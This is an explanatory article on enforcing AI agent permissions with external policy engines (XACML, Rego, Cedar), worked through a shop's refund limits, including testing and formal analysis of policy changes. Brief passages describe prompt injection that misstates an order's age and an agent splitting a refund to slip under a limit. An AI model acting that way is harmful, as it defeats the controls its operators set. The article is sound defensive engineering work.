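# Policy-as-code for AI agent permissions: external decision points and their audit records

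## Access decisions made outside the application

Policy-as-code for AI agent permissions means writing rules for what an AI agent may do in a form that a program can evaluate, and checking each of the agent's actions against those rules before the action takes effect. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, such as an order database or a payment service. People keep the rules in text files, which they version, review and test like other software. A separate program that the agent can't control, called the policy engine, evaluates the rules, and each decision is logged.

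For example, an online shop might permit its customer-service agent to issue refunds under $500 but forbid any refund on an order more than 90 days old. Request A, for $350 on a 20-day-old order, is allowed. Request B, for $620 on an order of the same age, is refused because no rule permits a refund that large. Request C, for $350 on a 120-day-old order, is refused because a rule expressly forbids it. Anyone who later reads the log will want to know which of these two reasons applied to a refusal.

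### Rules buried in application code

The easiest place to put a refund limit is in the program that issues refunds, where it takes one line of code. But a shop may issue refunds through a staff console, a mobile app and a nightly batch job, each with its own copy of that line. If the finance department lowers the limit to $400, someone has to find and change every copy, then release each program again. If they miss a copy, that program keeps issuing refunds up to the old limit without an error message. An auditor who wants to know the current limit has to read the source code of all three programs.

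Godik and Moses (2002), in *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)*, described the same problem at the scale of a large company. Human resources, legal and finance each owned part of the security policy, but mail servers, remote-access systems and other platforms enforced it, and administrators configured each platform separately. Changing the policy was therefore "expensive and unreliable", and nobody could get a consolidated view of the safeguards in force. Vendors made this worse by shipping products with the widest possible privileges so that they would work for any customer. Administrators had to restrict access through configuration, and a setting they overlooked left access open.

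Their remedy was a common language for access rules, with one place to manage them. Their list of the work such rules need includes writing, reviewing, testing, approving, analyzing and withdrawing them, and is close to what practitioners now mean by policy-as-code.

### Enforcement points and decision points

XACML separates making access decisions from enforcing them, two jobs that application code usually mixes. An enforcement point intercepts a request, queries a decision point and carries out the answer. The decision point only evaluates the request against the rules. A third component supplies facts, and a fourth manages the rules.

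| Component | Job | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement point (PEP) | Intercepts the request and carries out the decision | Software in front of the refund tool |
| Policy decision point (PDP) | Evaluates the request against the rules | The policy engine |
| Policy information point (PIP) | Supplies facts that the rules need | The order database |
| Policy administration point (PAP) | Lets people create and manage the rules | The store of reviewed rule files |

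Every request involves a subject (the user, agent or service on whose behalf it is made), an action, a resource, and a context containing any other facts relevant to the decision, such as the time. Web servers and mail programs format their requests differently, so XACML puts a translator, the context handler, between them and the decision point. The handler collects missing facts from the information point, builds a request in a standard form, and translates the decision back for the enforcement point. People can therefore write a rule once, without knowing which program will enforce it.

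An XACML decision point can return four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no policy covers the request, and Indeterminate when evaluation gives no definite answer. In the data flow that Godik and Moses set out, the enforcement point grants access on a Permit and refuses it otherwise. A policy can also attach obligations, operations the enforcement point must perform along with the decision, such as notifying a supervisor. XACML 1.0 requires the enforcement point to deny access if it does not understand an obligation.

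Request C matches two of the shop's rules, one permitting refunds under $500 and the other forbidding refunds on old orders. A policy language therefore needs a way to combine conflicting results, and XACML lets the policy author choose the method. Under "deny-overrides", a single Deny is enough to refuse the refund, so the shop keeps its $350. Under "permit-overrides", the customer gets the refund. Under "first-applicable", the outcome depends on which rule comes first in the file. A reviewer who reads only the two rules cannot tell what will happen to C.

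OASIS (2003), a standards consortium, announced in February of that year that its members had ratified XACML. The language's architecture has lasted better than its syntax, and KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* notes that authorization products follow the XACML design even where they do not support XACML itself. Newer policy languages such as Rego and Cedar also fit this design, and Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, still refer to XACML for the definitions of the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point.

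### What NIST added

Two publications from NIST, the US standards institute, brought the model into government practice. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) covers the kind of rule a decision point should evaluate. Older systems mostly grant access by identity or role, so anyone with the role of refund clerk may issue refunds. Attribute-based access control evaluates characteristics of the subject and the resource, together with conditions such as the time of day. In the guide's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, without anyone editing a rule. The refund limits also need attribute-based control, because a plain role can specify who issues refunds but can't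 limit them by amount or by the age of the order.

Hu and colleagues also separated the policy that people write in ordinary language from the "digital policy" that a machine enforces, and warned that the first may be too ambiguous to encode easily. In the shop's rule, for example, "more than 90 days old" could count from the purchase or from the delivery, and whoever writes the digital version has to pick one. Hu and colleagues added that if a system decides on attributes alone and does not tie each decision to a user's identity, the organization can no longer hold anyone accountable.

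*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) addresses where and how often access is checked. Many organizations had defended the edge of their network and given broad access to anyone who had logged in. Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside, so it calls for a decision on each request and grants only the least privilege the task requires. The paper compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then wait in a boarding area where everyone is trusted. Because the enforcement point cannot apply controls beyond its own position, the paper advises moving it close to the resource and keeping the trusted area behind it small.

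Their model divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The KuppingerCole analyst thought this division added confusion and no value. For agents, it matters more that one of the tenets grants access per session, even though zero trust is defined in terms of per-request decisions. The system may have established trust only "sometime recently". A person may take a few consequential actions in a session, but an agent can make dozens of tool calls in a minute, and a check at the start of the session would not cover the arguments of any of those calls.

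The zero trust model also includes a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects security logs, searches them and raises alerts.

### Complete mediation and default deny

Moving access decisions out of the application achieves little unless the system also follows two of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. The principle of fail-safe defaults, now usually called default deny, requires it to refuse any request that no policy permits.

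A policy file alone cannot guarantee complete mediation, the checking of every access, because that depends on the whole installation. Suppose the refund tool sits behind an enforcement point, but the agent can also run scripts and has the payment provider's key in its environment. A script can then send $620 straight to a customer without the decision point receiving a request. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement layer for agents built at the data company Redpanda, and states that its guarantees assume every relevant call passes through the proxy. Hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough, the paper adds, because a hidden tool may still be callable. The condition seems hard to meet in practice. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that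 least privilege had become a staple of security work while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

Default deny refuses request B because no rule permits it. The shop's only rule that forbids anything concerns old orders, so a system that allowed whatever no rule forbids would pay the $620. If a policy author forgets a rule, default deny blocks a legitimate refund and somebody complains, whereas default allow lets a bad refund through and quite possibly nobody notices. Default deny can also cover breakdowns. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a call starts as denied and stays denied if the system fails to identify the agent, load the policy or evaluate it. This reduces availability, since refunds stop whenever the decision point does.

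### Tool calls and borrowed credentials

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next step. This loop may run many times for one task, and an enforcement point fits naturally between the tool call and its execution. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* demonstrates this in OpenClaw, an agent framework. The modified framework intercepts each tool call just before it runs and sends a request to an external decision point, and the agent itself contains no authorization logic.

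Agents need such a check partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a customer's email or a record a tool returns. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted instructions and propose a call that nobody in charge of the agent wanted.

Even without an attacker, the agent's credential usually doesn't match its task. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that summarizes the issues of one engineering project, using a service credential that can read many projects. The issue tracker accepts a read of any of them. A human employee with the same access would open the few records the work required, while an agent can read every record the credential covers. Likewise, a support worker's account at the shop might allow refunds of any size, because the shop relies on training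 and a supervisor to keep them sensible. An agent given that account has neither the training nor the supervisor. Narrower access tokens help, but only if the service that issues them has information about the agent's assignment and every system behind it can enforce the restriction.

Millstone and colleagues argue against putting the refund limits in the agent's instructions, because the same model would then have to interpret untrusted text and enforce its own limits, and a successful injection could disable that enforcement. They tested agents that had their restrictions in the prompt, with and without external enforcement, on four models and against mock versions of two business systems. Without enforcement, 57.6% of trials in the main comparison ended with protected data reaching the agent or its answer, or with a forbidden action completed. With enforcement, 0.2% did. Agents with enforcement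 also completed fewer tasks (60.9% against 79.1%), but some of the lost completions were ones that should not have happened, and enforcement scored about 22 points higher on the paper's measure of work that was both useful and safe. The developers were testing their own design, and the enforcement layer filtered data as well as refusing calls, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to yes-or-no decisions. It is still large enough to count against relying on the prompt alone.

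### Request A from proposal to log

With those parts in place, the $350 refund takes the following course.

1. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model reads the message and proposes a call to the refund tool, with the order number and the amount as arguments.
2. The enforcement point intercepts the call. No money has moved.
3. The enforcement point assembles the request. The subject is the agent, the action is a refund, the resource is the order, and the context includes the amount. The platform supplies the agent's identity, and the order database supplies the order's age of 20 days.
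4. The decision point starts from refusal and evaluates the rules. The amount is under $500, so the permitting rule applies. The order is not more than 90 days old, so the forbidding rule does not. The decision point returns "allow".
5. The policy engine writes a decision record, the log entry for this one decision, which the shop can forward to its SIEM.
6. The enforcement point releases the call, with exactly the arguments that the decision covered. The refund tool pays out, and the result goes back to the model, which tells the customer.

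The source of the facts in step 3 matters. The model has to propose the amount, and the check still works because the tool pays that same amount. But if the enforcement point also took the order's age from the model's arguments, a planted instruction to describe a 120-day-old order as 20 days old would turn request C into request A, and the decision point would correctly apply its rules to a false age.

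B and C follow the same course until the decision point refuses them, so the tool never runs. Sources disagree about how much the agent should then be told. In the OpenClaw demonstration, the refusal comes with a reason and, where appropriate, a hint about what the policy might allow, so that the agent can replan. Millstone and colleagues' design returns an opaque failure, without policy names or internal reasons. The first approach makes the agent more useful, but an agent that learns of the $500 limit from B's refusal could propose two refunds of $310, each of which would pass on its own.

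## How Rego and Cedar evaluate a request, 2016–2024

Once the enforcement point has assembled a request, the policy language determines how the decision point evaluates it. Most of the agent systems described here use Rego or Cedar. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that the company Styra began in 2016. People use Rego to validate resources and filter data as well as to control access. Cedar, which AWS released as open source in 2023, handles only access decisions.

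The shop can write its refund rules in a few lines of Rego or Cedar, and both engines decide requests A, B and C correctly. The engines differ in how much they report about a refusal. With either one, the shop may refund an old order if the request doesn't include the order's age.

### Rego rules as queries

OPA works with two documents in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The input document is the request. The data document holds facts that OPA keeps between requests, such as a table of limits. For request A, the input might be `{"action": "refund", "amount": 350, "order_age_days": 20}`, and the data might be `{"limits": {"amount": 500, "age_days": 90}}`. If the finance department lowers the limit to $400, it changes one number in the data and does not edit the rules.

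```rego
package refunds

import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.amount < data.limits.amount
    not too_old
}

too_old if input.order_age_days > data.limits.age_days
```

A Rego rule gives a name a value if every line of the rule's body holds. The value is `true` unless the rule specifies another, as Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains. The enforcement point requests the value of `allow` from OPA, so each decision is a query over the two documents.

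For request A, $350 is below the limit and the order is 20 days old, so `too_old` gets no value, `not too_old` succeeds, and `allow` is true. For request B, $620 is over the limit, so the body fails and `allow` defaults to false. For request C, the amount is below the limit, but the order is 120 days old, which is more than 90, so `too_old` is true, `not too_old` fails, and `allow` defaults to false.

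Without the `default` line, the answer to B and C would be undefined, meaning no rule gave `allow` a value. An older edition of Open Policy Agent's documentation shows this result as "undefined decision". If the enforcement point blocks a call only when it receives `false`, the $620 would go out.

Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* uses the `default` keyword to give a rule a value when its result would otherwise be undefined. In its example, the input lists "admin" among a user's roles, but the rule looks for a field called `admin`, which doesn't exist. The default makes the result false instead of undefined.

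OPA does not add `default allow := false` automatically. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cedar* that Rego has no built-in concepts of allowing and denying. Each policy author has to encode them, and later readers have to work out the encoding. A policy author could also write `default allow := true`, and a reviewer would have to notice the one changed word.

B and C both come back as a bare `false`, so a log of these answers would not show which rule, if any, stopped the refund. Rego policies can return structured data as well as true or false, and the author could add a rule that collects reasons:

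```rego
reasons contains "order_too_old" if too_old
```

The set is empty for B and has one member for C. But the author has to think of it, and the enforcement point has to request it.

### The same rules in Cedar

A Cedar policy begins with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`. The scope comes next and specifies which principals (Cedar's word for subjects), actions and resources the policy covers. Optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions, as Cedar's guide to policy construction sets out.

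```cedar
// refund-limit
permit (
    principal is Agent,
    action == Action::"Refund",
    resource is Order
)
when { context.amount < 500 };

// refund-window
forbid (
    principal is Agent,
    action == Action::"Refund",
    resource is Order
)
when { resource.ageDays > 90 };
```

Principals, actions and resources are entities, each with a type and an ID, such as `Order::"5521"`. An entity can have attributes, such as an order's age, and can belong to groups. The context here holds the amount in whole dollars. A shop that refunds cents could use Cedar's decimal type and write the condition as `context.amount.lessThan(decimal("500.00"))`.

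Cedar's engine collects the policies that are true of the request. If S is that set, the rule for combining them is:

Allow if and only if permits(S) ≠ ∅ and forbids(S) = ∅

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. The engine returns its decision along with the determining policies, which are the satisfied permits for an Allow and any satisfied forbids for a Deny.

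- **Request A:** `refund-limit` is true and `refund-window` is false. Cedar allows the refund, and the determining policy is `refund-limit`.
- **Request B:** both policies are false. Cedar denies the refund, and the list of determining policies is empty.
- **Request C:** both policies are true. The forbid wins, so Cedar denies the refund, and the determining policy is `refund-window`.

A reader of the log can therefore tell B from C without extra work by the policy author. However, the list may not include everything wrong with a request. For example, a $620 refund on a 120-day-old order would produce the same determining policy as C, and the response would not show that the amount was also too high.

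If someone later adds a policy that permits refunds up to $1,000 for loyal customers, B may be allowed, but C will still be refused whatever permits are added. One reason Cedar's documentation gives for this design is that a reader can understand a forbid without knowing what permits exist now or will exist later.

The rule works on a set of policies, so their order in the file has no effect. Unlike XACML, Cedar has only this one way of combining results. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that no policy can refer to another. In the Rego example above, `allow` depends on `too_old`, so changing `too_old` can change the result of `allow`.

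Cedar also has no general loops, and a policy cannot store anything. Evaluation always ends, and the same request with the same entities and policies always gets the same answer. But because Cedar can't keep a record of past refunds, it can't detect a large refund split into two small ones unless the shop keeps a running total elsewhere and supplies it with each request. The Rego version has the same limitation, since OPA's data document contains a total only if another program keeps it current.

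AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives nearly the same pair of rules for AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. One permits refunds under $500, and the other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The published forbid rule reads the order date from the tool call's arguments, which the language model writes, so a misstated date could get past the rule unless the refund tool checks it. The version above takes the order's age from the order entity instead. According to the same post, other facts, such as a customer's loyalty tier, come from a signed login token that the model can't alter.

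AWS also writes that a request over $500 "will always be denied". That is true if these are the only two policies, but B's refusal depends on nobody adding a broader permit.

### When a fact is missing

Suppose the order database is slow, and the enforcement point sends request C without the order's age.

In Rego, a comparison with a missing field is undefined, so `too_old` gets no value, `not too_old` succeeds, and OPA returns true. The agent refunds $350 on a 120-day-old order. The `default` line doesn't prevent this, because `allow` has a value. If the `age_days` limit is missing from the data document, the same thing happens to every request, whatever the order's age.

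In Cedar, reading a missing attribute is an error, and the engine skips any policy that raises one. It skips `refund-window`, finds that `refund-limit` is true, and allows the refund. Unlike Rego, Cedar also includes the ID of the failed policy and details of the error in its response.

| Request | Rego `allow` | Cedar decision | Determining policy | Policy with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $350, 20 days | true | Allow | `refund-limit` | none |
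| B: $620, 20 days | false | Deny | none | none |
| C: $350, 120 days | false | Deny | `refund-window` | none |
| C with no age | true | Allow | `refund-limit` | `refund-window` |
| A with no amount | false | Deny | none | `refund-limit` |

In the last row, the missing fact is harmless because it disables a permit, so default deny applies. In both languages, missing facts are dangerous when they disable rules that take access away.

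One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes the same failure with a network rule. A permit let everyone connect to any endpoint, and a forbid blocked the administrators' endpoint unless a context field marked the request as coming from the administrators' network. The policy author expected the field to be false for ordinary requests, but the application left it out. The forbid raised an error, so Cedar skipped it and outsiders could connect to the administrators' endpoint.

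Cedar's designers deliberately chose to skip policies that raise errors. They considered denying every request for which any policy raises an error, but an application that works well with 100 policies could then start refusing everyone because the 101st has a mistake. Other modes came up during development, according to a comment in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0, but skipping is still the only one available. An application can check the errors and override the decision. For an agent that moves money, the enforcement point should probably refuse any Allow that arrives with an error. A broken policy might then stop all refunds for an afternoon, but the shop would find out at once.

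The policy author can also handle the missing fact in the policy. One obvious repair makes things worse:

```cedar
when { resource has ageDays && resource.ageDays > 90 }
```

If the age is missing, this condition is false and raises no error. Cedar still allows the refund, and the response no longer contains the one sign that something went wrong. The repair that One Cloud Please recommends for the network rule puts the check in an `unless` clause, and for refunds it becomes:

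```cedar
unless { resource has ageDays && resource.ageDays <= 90 }
```

Now the `forbid` applies to every refund unless the order is known to be at most 90 days old. The equivalent change in Rego is to drop `not too_old` and put `input.order_age_days <= data.limits.age_days` in the body of `allow`. Both policies now require evidence that the order is recent before allowing a refund, whereas the original rule required evidence that it was old before denying one.

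### Types and the schema

Cedar can catch some of these mistakes before the shop puts a policy into use. The policy author writes a schema that lists the types of entities, their attributes, and the kinds of request each action accepts:

```cedar
entity Agent;
entity Order { ageDays?: Long };
action Refund appliesTo {
    principal: [Agent],
    resource: [Order],
    context: { amount: Long }
};
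```

The question mark makes `ageDays` optional. Cedar's validator then rejects the original `refund-window` because the policy reads `ageDays` without checking that it exists. The validator also rejects misspelled names and comparisons between a number and text, and it warns about policies that can never be true.

Cedar evaluates only as much of a condition as it needs, so a misspelled attribute can go unnoticed. One Cloud Please gives the example of a login rule that accepts either a request from the primary site or an emergency account, but misspells the attribute that marks an emergency account. While the primary site worked, Cedar never evaluated the second half of the condition, so the error would not have appeared until the emergency account had to log in from elsewhere.

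Types also protect against an agent that names the wrong kind of resource. In another of One Cloud Please's cases, a policy meant for tickets let people redeem any resource whose `active` attribute was true. Alice's ticket was inactive, but her user account also had an `active` attribute, which was true. If the application accepted any resource ID she supplied, she could give her account's ID instead of the ticket's, and the policy would allow the request. Cedar had no operator for checking an entity's type in 2023. It has since added `is`, which the refund policies use in `resource is Order`.

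Cutler and colleagues proved that a policy that passes validation raises no type or missing-attribute errors, but the proof applies only when the request and entity data match the schema. If the schema declares `ageDays` as required and the database doesn't supply it, a validated policy that reads it still raises an error, and Cedar skips the policy. The shop therefore has to check the incoming data as well as the policies. The validator also doesn't rule out some other errors, such as arithmetic overflow.

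The proof is one of several that Cutler and colleagues carried out in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that a satisfied forbid always leads to a Deny, that Cedar never allows a request without a satisfied permit, and that the engine can safely ignore policies it classifies as irrelevant. To find the relevant ones, Cedar files each policy under the principal and resource named in its scope, or under "any". If an agent and an order each belong to one group, the engine checks three headings for each (the entity, its group, and "any"), for a total of nine combinations, regardless of how many policies the store contains.

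These proofs concern a model of Cedar, but the engine that people run is a separate Rust program. To check that the two behave the same way, the developers give both the same randomly generated policies and requests and compare the outputs. By 2024 their testing had found nearly two dozen bugs.

### Speed

Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, also timed Cedar against Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source engine that decides access by following relationships between users and resources. They used three applications: a document store modeled on Google Drive, a code host modeled on GitHub, and a small to-do list called TinyTodo. For each size of each application, they generated 200 random datasets and ran 500 random requests against each. They timed only the decision, with everything already in memory, and excluded network traffic, storage and policy parsing.

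| Application | Cedar's speed relative to OpenFGA | Cedar's speed relative to Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | 28.7× | 60.4× |
| Code host | 34.4× | 80.8× |
| To-do list | 35.2× | 42.8× |

These ratios compare median times, averaged over all the sizes tested. As the document store grew from 5 each of users, groups, documents and folders to 50 of each, Cedar's median rose from 4 to 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), OpenFGA's from 89 to 219, and Rego's from 76 to 676.

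The choice of applications accounts for part of the gap. In all three, permissions pass down through nested groups or folders. Cedar and OpenFGA have built-in operations for this, while the Rego policies had to search the groups on every request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the group memberships in advance. They also report that OpenFGA's developers intended its in-memory store mainly for debugging and had not optimized it. The refund rules involve no nesting, so these ratios are weak evidence of how the engines would compare at the shop.

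They also matter less for agents than for busy web services. In the document store, at the largest size, the slowest 1% of decisions took about 3 milliseconds or more with OpenFGA and about 2 or more with Rego. A language model usually takes far longer than that to write the tool call, so engine speed seems a weak reason for an agent's developer to choose Cedar.

### Security comparisons

In August 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Cedar, Rego, and OpenFGA Policy Languages*, a comparative assessment commissioned by AWS, which owns Cedar. The assessment used threat modeling, in which analysts reason about what could go wrong. According to Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, it aimed to identify threats that apply to policy languages in general, find the language features that reduce them, and recommend improvements.

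Teleport, which sells access-control software, funded the security firm Doyensec to build a test framework that evaluates policies in isolated containers and compares each result with the expected one. The framework covers Rego, Cedar, OpenFGA and Teleport's own engine. Of its 27 test cases, Rego passed 7 and failed 18, and Cedar passed 17 and failed 4. The rest did not apply.

Many of the results behind those totals are predictions, including three of Cedar's four failures. Rego failed a test with 1,000 sets of data but passed the same test with 10,000 and 100,000, which is hard to explain if the test measures scaling. Teleport itself advises against using the framework to compare engines and recommends it for tracking one engine across versions.

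Individual tests are more informative, and several match the behavior of the refund rules. Rego failed a test that checks whether negating an undefined value produces the expected denial, which is the problem with `not too_old`. It also failed a test that checks whether deny rules still hold when a runtime error occurs. Teleport predicts that Cedar fails this second test too, as expected, since Cedar skips policies with errors.

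Some Rego features can cause other failures. A Rego policy can make network requests, so its answer may depend on what another server returns at that moment. It can also match text against regular expressions, some of which take a very long time on carefully chosen input. An agent's tool calls can contain text that an attacker wrote, so a slow pattern could delay the decision point. Cedar's designers left out regular expressions for safety and included only simple wildcards.

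### Access through relationships

Some permissions depend more on how users and objects are connected than on amounts and dates. Google built Zanzibar to handle these permissions and uses it across its cloud products. OpenFGA, which began at the identity company Auth0, follows the same design. Both store relationships, each made up of a user, a relation and an object, and answer a request by looking for a chain of relationships that connects the user to the object.

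Suppose the shop's agent acts for a support worker named Dana and should open only the orders she could open. The shop stores three relationships: Dana is a member of the north team, the north team handles customer 118, and customer 118 placed order 5521. A short model specifies that anyone on the team that handles a customer may view that customer's orders. When the agent tries to open the order, the engine follows the relationships from Dana to order 5521 and allows the request. If Dana changes teams, the shop deletes one relationship without editing a policy.

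This arrangement fits shared documents, nested folders and large organizations, where permissions change every day as people join projects and share files. The engine also stores the relationships itself, while an application that uses Cedar has to decide which facts are relevant and supply them with the request. The arrangement is a poor fit for the refund limits. Cutler and colleagues rate Zanzibar as having no support for rules about attributes, and there is no sensible relationship to define between an agent and every amount below $500.

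Cedar can express many relationship rules through groups and attributes. Cutler and colleagues rewrote two of OpenFGA's example applications in Cedar, but they simplified the code-hosting application by giving each repository one owning organization, while OpenFGA allows several owners. A shop with both kinds of rule could use OpenFGA to decide which orders the agent may open and Cedar to decide how much it may refund.

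### What Cedar gives up for analysis

Rego can express more than Cedar. Suppose the shop caps refunds at the total price of the items the customer sent back. A Rego rule can add up the prices of those items. Cedar can't, so the application has to calculate the total and pass it in. Rego can also return a list of problems or the largest refund allowed, whereas Cedar returns only a decision and its diagnostics. Styra's *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* also criticizes Cedar on practical grounds for having only one official library, for Rust. A program in any language can query OPA over HTTP.

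In return, Cedar lets software answer questions about every possible request at once. The shop can test its policies only on requests somebody thought of, but it might want to know whether a rewritten set of policies allows any refund that the old set refused. Cedar's tools turn both sets into logical formulas and give them to a solver, which either proves that no such request exists or produces one. Cutler and colleagues designed the language so that the solver can always reach an answer, with no missed differences and no false alarms. They argue on paper that the translation into formulas has these properties, and in 2024 they were still working on a machine-checked proof. In their tests, answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average. AWS has built this method into a tool called Cedar Analysis.

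No such tool is possible for Rego in general, because Rego comes from Datalog, a query language for which no procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. A team that keeps to simple Rego might still analyze its own policies, but it has to enforce that limit itself.

Because of these restrictions, the application adds up the returned items for Cedar. This moves part of the refund rule back into application code, where the policy reviewer won't see it and the solver can't check it. Cutler and colleagues make the same complaint about Rego when the application works out group memberships in advance to save time. If the code that adds up the prices has a bug, the shop may pay out too much even when Cedar Analysis has proved the policy correct.

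## Version control, tests and proofs for policy changes

The fix to the 90-day rule changes one line so that the rule refuses refunds on orders with no recorded age. This closes a loophole, but it may also deny refunds to customers whose orders simply lack a date, and a mistake in the same line could allow refunds on every old order. The shop can therefore review the edit, run automatic checks and try it on live traffic before releasing it, and keep a way to undo it.

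OPA comes with a test runner and a system for distributing rules, while Cedar has a validator and Cedar Analysis. A team would normally pick one engine, but the edit is equally small in both, so each step appears here in the language with the better tool for it.

### Commit and review

The shop keeps its policies, schema and tests in a repository, which preserves every version of every file along with who changed it and when. The policy author proposes the edit there, and a reviewer compares the two versions:

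```diff
 forbid (
     principal is Agent,
     action == Action::"Refund",
     resource is Order
 )
-when { resource.ageDays > 90 };
+unless { resource has ageDays && resource.ageDays <= 90 };
```

A programmer can check the syntax, but someone from finance should also approve the edit, because the finance department should decide whether a customer with an undated order has to wait for a person. When the author merges the edit, the repository gives that version a commit hash, an identifier the shop can later use to work out which rules were running.

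The version-control record is reliable only if nobody changes the rules elsewhere. In an example from AWS's *PolicyValidationMode*, a developer declares an AgentCore policy in the code that sets up the cloud installation, so the policy can go through the same review as the rest of that code. If staff can also edit policies in a web console, the reviewed file may no longer match the rule in force.

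Automatic checks can run on every proposal. A guide by Common Fate shows how to run Cedar's validator on a policy repository. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AgentCore checks again when it receives a policy, comparing it with the schemas of all the gateways that use the same policy engine. In one of AWS's examples, AgentCore rejects a policy that names a tool no gateway offers.

### Tests for A, B, C and the boundary values

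A validator can catch a misspelled attribute, but it has no way to know that someone typed 900 instead of 90. For that the author writes tests, each with a request and the expected answer. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes a command, `opa test`, that runs every rule whose name starts with `test_`. One such rule can go through a list of cases in a separate data file:

```rego
package refunds_test

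import rego.v1
import data.refunds

test_refund[name] if {
    some name, tc in data.cases
    request := object.union({"action": "refund"}, tc.facts)
    result := refunds.allow with input as request
        with data.limits as {"amount": 500, "age_days": 90}
    result == tc.allow
}
```

The `with` keyword substitutes the test's own request and limits for the real ones. For the refund policy, the file needs at least these cases:

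| Case | Amount | Order age | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $350 | 20 days | allow | allow |
| B | $620 | 20 days | refuse | refuse |
| C | $350 | 120 days | refuse | refuse |
| Just under the limit | $499.99 | 20 days | allow | allow |
| At the limit | $500 | 20 days | refuse | refuse |
| Last day | $350 | 90 days | allow | allow |
| One day late | $350 | 91 days | refuse | refuse |
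| No age | $350 | missing | allow | refuse |

The last column lists the expected answers. Only the case with no age fails under the old rule, so the table shows that the edit fixes that fault and leaves the other seven answers unchanged.

A, B and C would not catch the most likely typing errors. If someone writes `<=` instead of `<` for the amount, the answers to all three stay the same, and the agent can refund exactly $500. The text of AWS's post on its own version of these rules mentions only refunds over $500, but the code also refuses refunds of exactly $500. A test at that amount shows whether the shop meant to allow it.

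The $499.99 case also shows a problem with the Cedar version, whose schema allows only whole numbers for the amount. If the enforcement point rounds $499.99 to $500, Cedar refuses a refund that the shop wanted to pay. To avoid this, the shop has to use Cedar's decimal type or count in cents. Similarly, in the 90-day case, the result for an order that is 90 days and one hour old depends on how the rule measures time. A rule that counts completed days allows the refund, but AWS's published rule refuses it because that rule adds 90 days to the order date and compares the result with the current time.

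A test run can succeed and still miss mistakes. If a misspelled name leaves `opa test` with nothing to run, the command still succeeds unless the author adds `--fail-on-empty`. OPA can report which lines of the policy the tests reached, but A and C alone reach every line of the original Rego policy without checking that the amount limit blocks anything. The tests above also supply their own limits, so they would all still pass if the finance department mistakenly changed the real limit to $4,000 instead of $400. The shop therefore needs a separate check on the data it deploys.

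### Replaying past requests

The shop's log of past decisions contains situations that nobody thought to test. Because `opa test` accepts cases from a data file, a short script can turn a month of logged requests into tests, with each recorded answer as the expected answer. Every failure is then a request on which the old and new rules disagree.

Suppose the replay finds 200 disagreements, all of them refunds that the old rule allowed and the new rule refuses. If 190 of those orders came from one import job that never fills in the date, the shop can fix the import before the new rule takes effect.

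Replay needs the facts as they stood when the engine made the decision. An order that was 80 days old in August is past the limit by October, so a script that looks up today's age would report false disagreements. The log also covers only what agents tried under the old rule, so it can't show whether an agent would respond to a new refusal by proposing a smaller refund.

### Cedar Analysis

Even a large replay covers only some of the requests an agent could make. To check policies against all possible requests, the shop can use Cedar Analysis, which AWS released as open source in June 2025. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the tool turns policies into formulas for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

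To compare two sets of policies, it is enough to look for a request that only the new set allows and for a request that only the old set allows. The two searches lead to one of four results:

| Request that only the new set allows | Request that only the old set allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | Equivalent |
| exists | none | More permissive |
| none | exists | Less permissive |
| exists | exists | Incomparable |

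In an example from AWS's post on Cedar and AgentCore, a policy lets an agent apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone then adds a condition to the exception:

```cedar
// before
unless { context.input.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"]) }

// after
unless {
    context.input.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"]) &&
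    context.input.orderQuantity > 200
}
```

The policy has gained a condition, so it looks stricter. Write *q* for the quantity and *L* for "the order includes a limited-edition product". The policy allows the discount under these formulas:

Before: q ≥ 50 and not L

After: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

A request that only the new version allows has to satisfy the "after" formula and fail the "before" formula, which simplifies to:

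L and 50 ≤ q ≤ 200

The old policy refused the discount for an order of 73 limited-edition units, and the new one grants it. No order loses the discount under the new policy, because every order without a limited-edition product gets the same answer as before. Cedar Analysis therefore reports "More permissive" for the discount policy and "Equivalent" for the unchanged refund policy in the same file.

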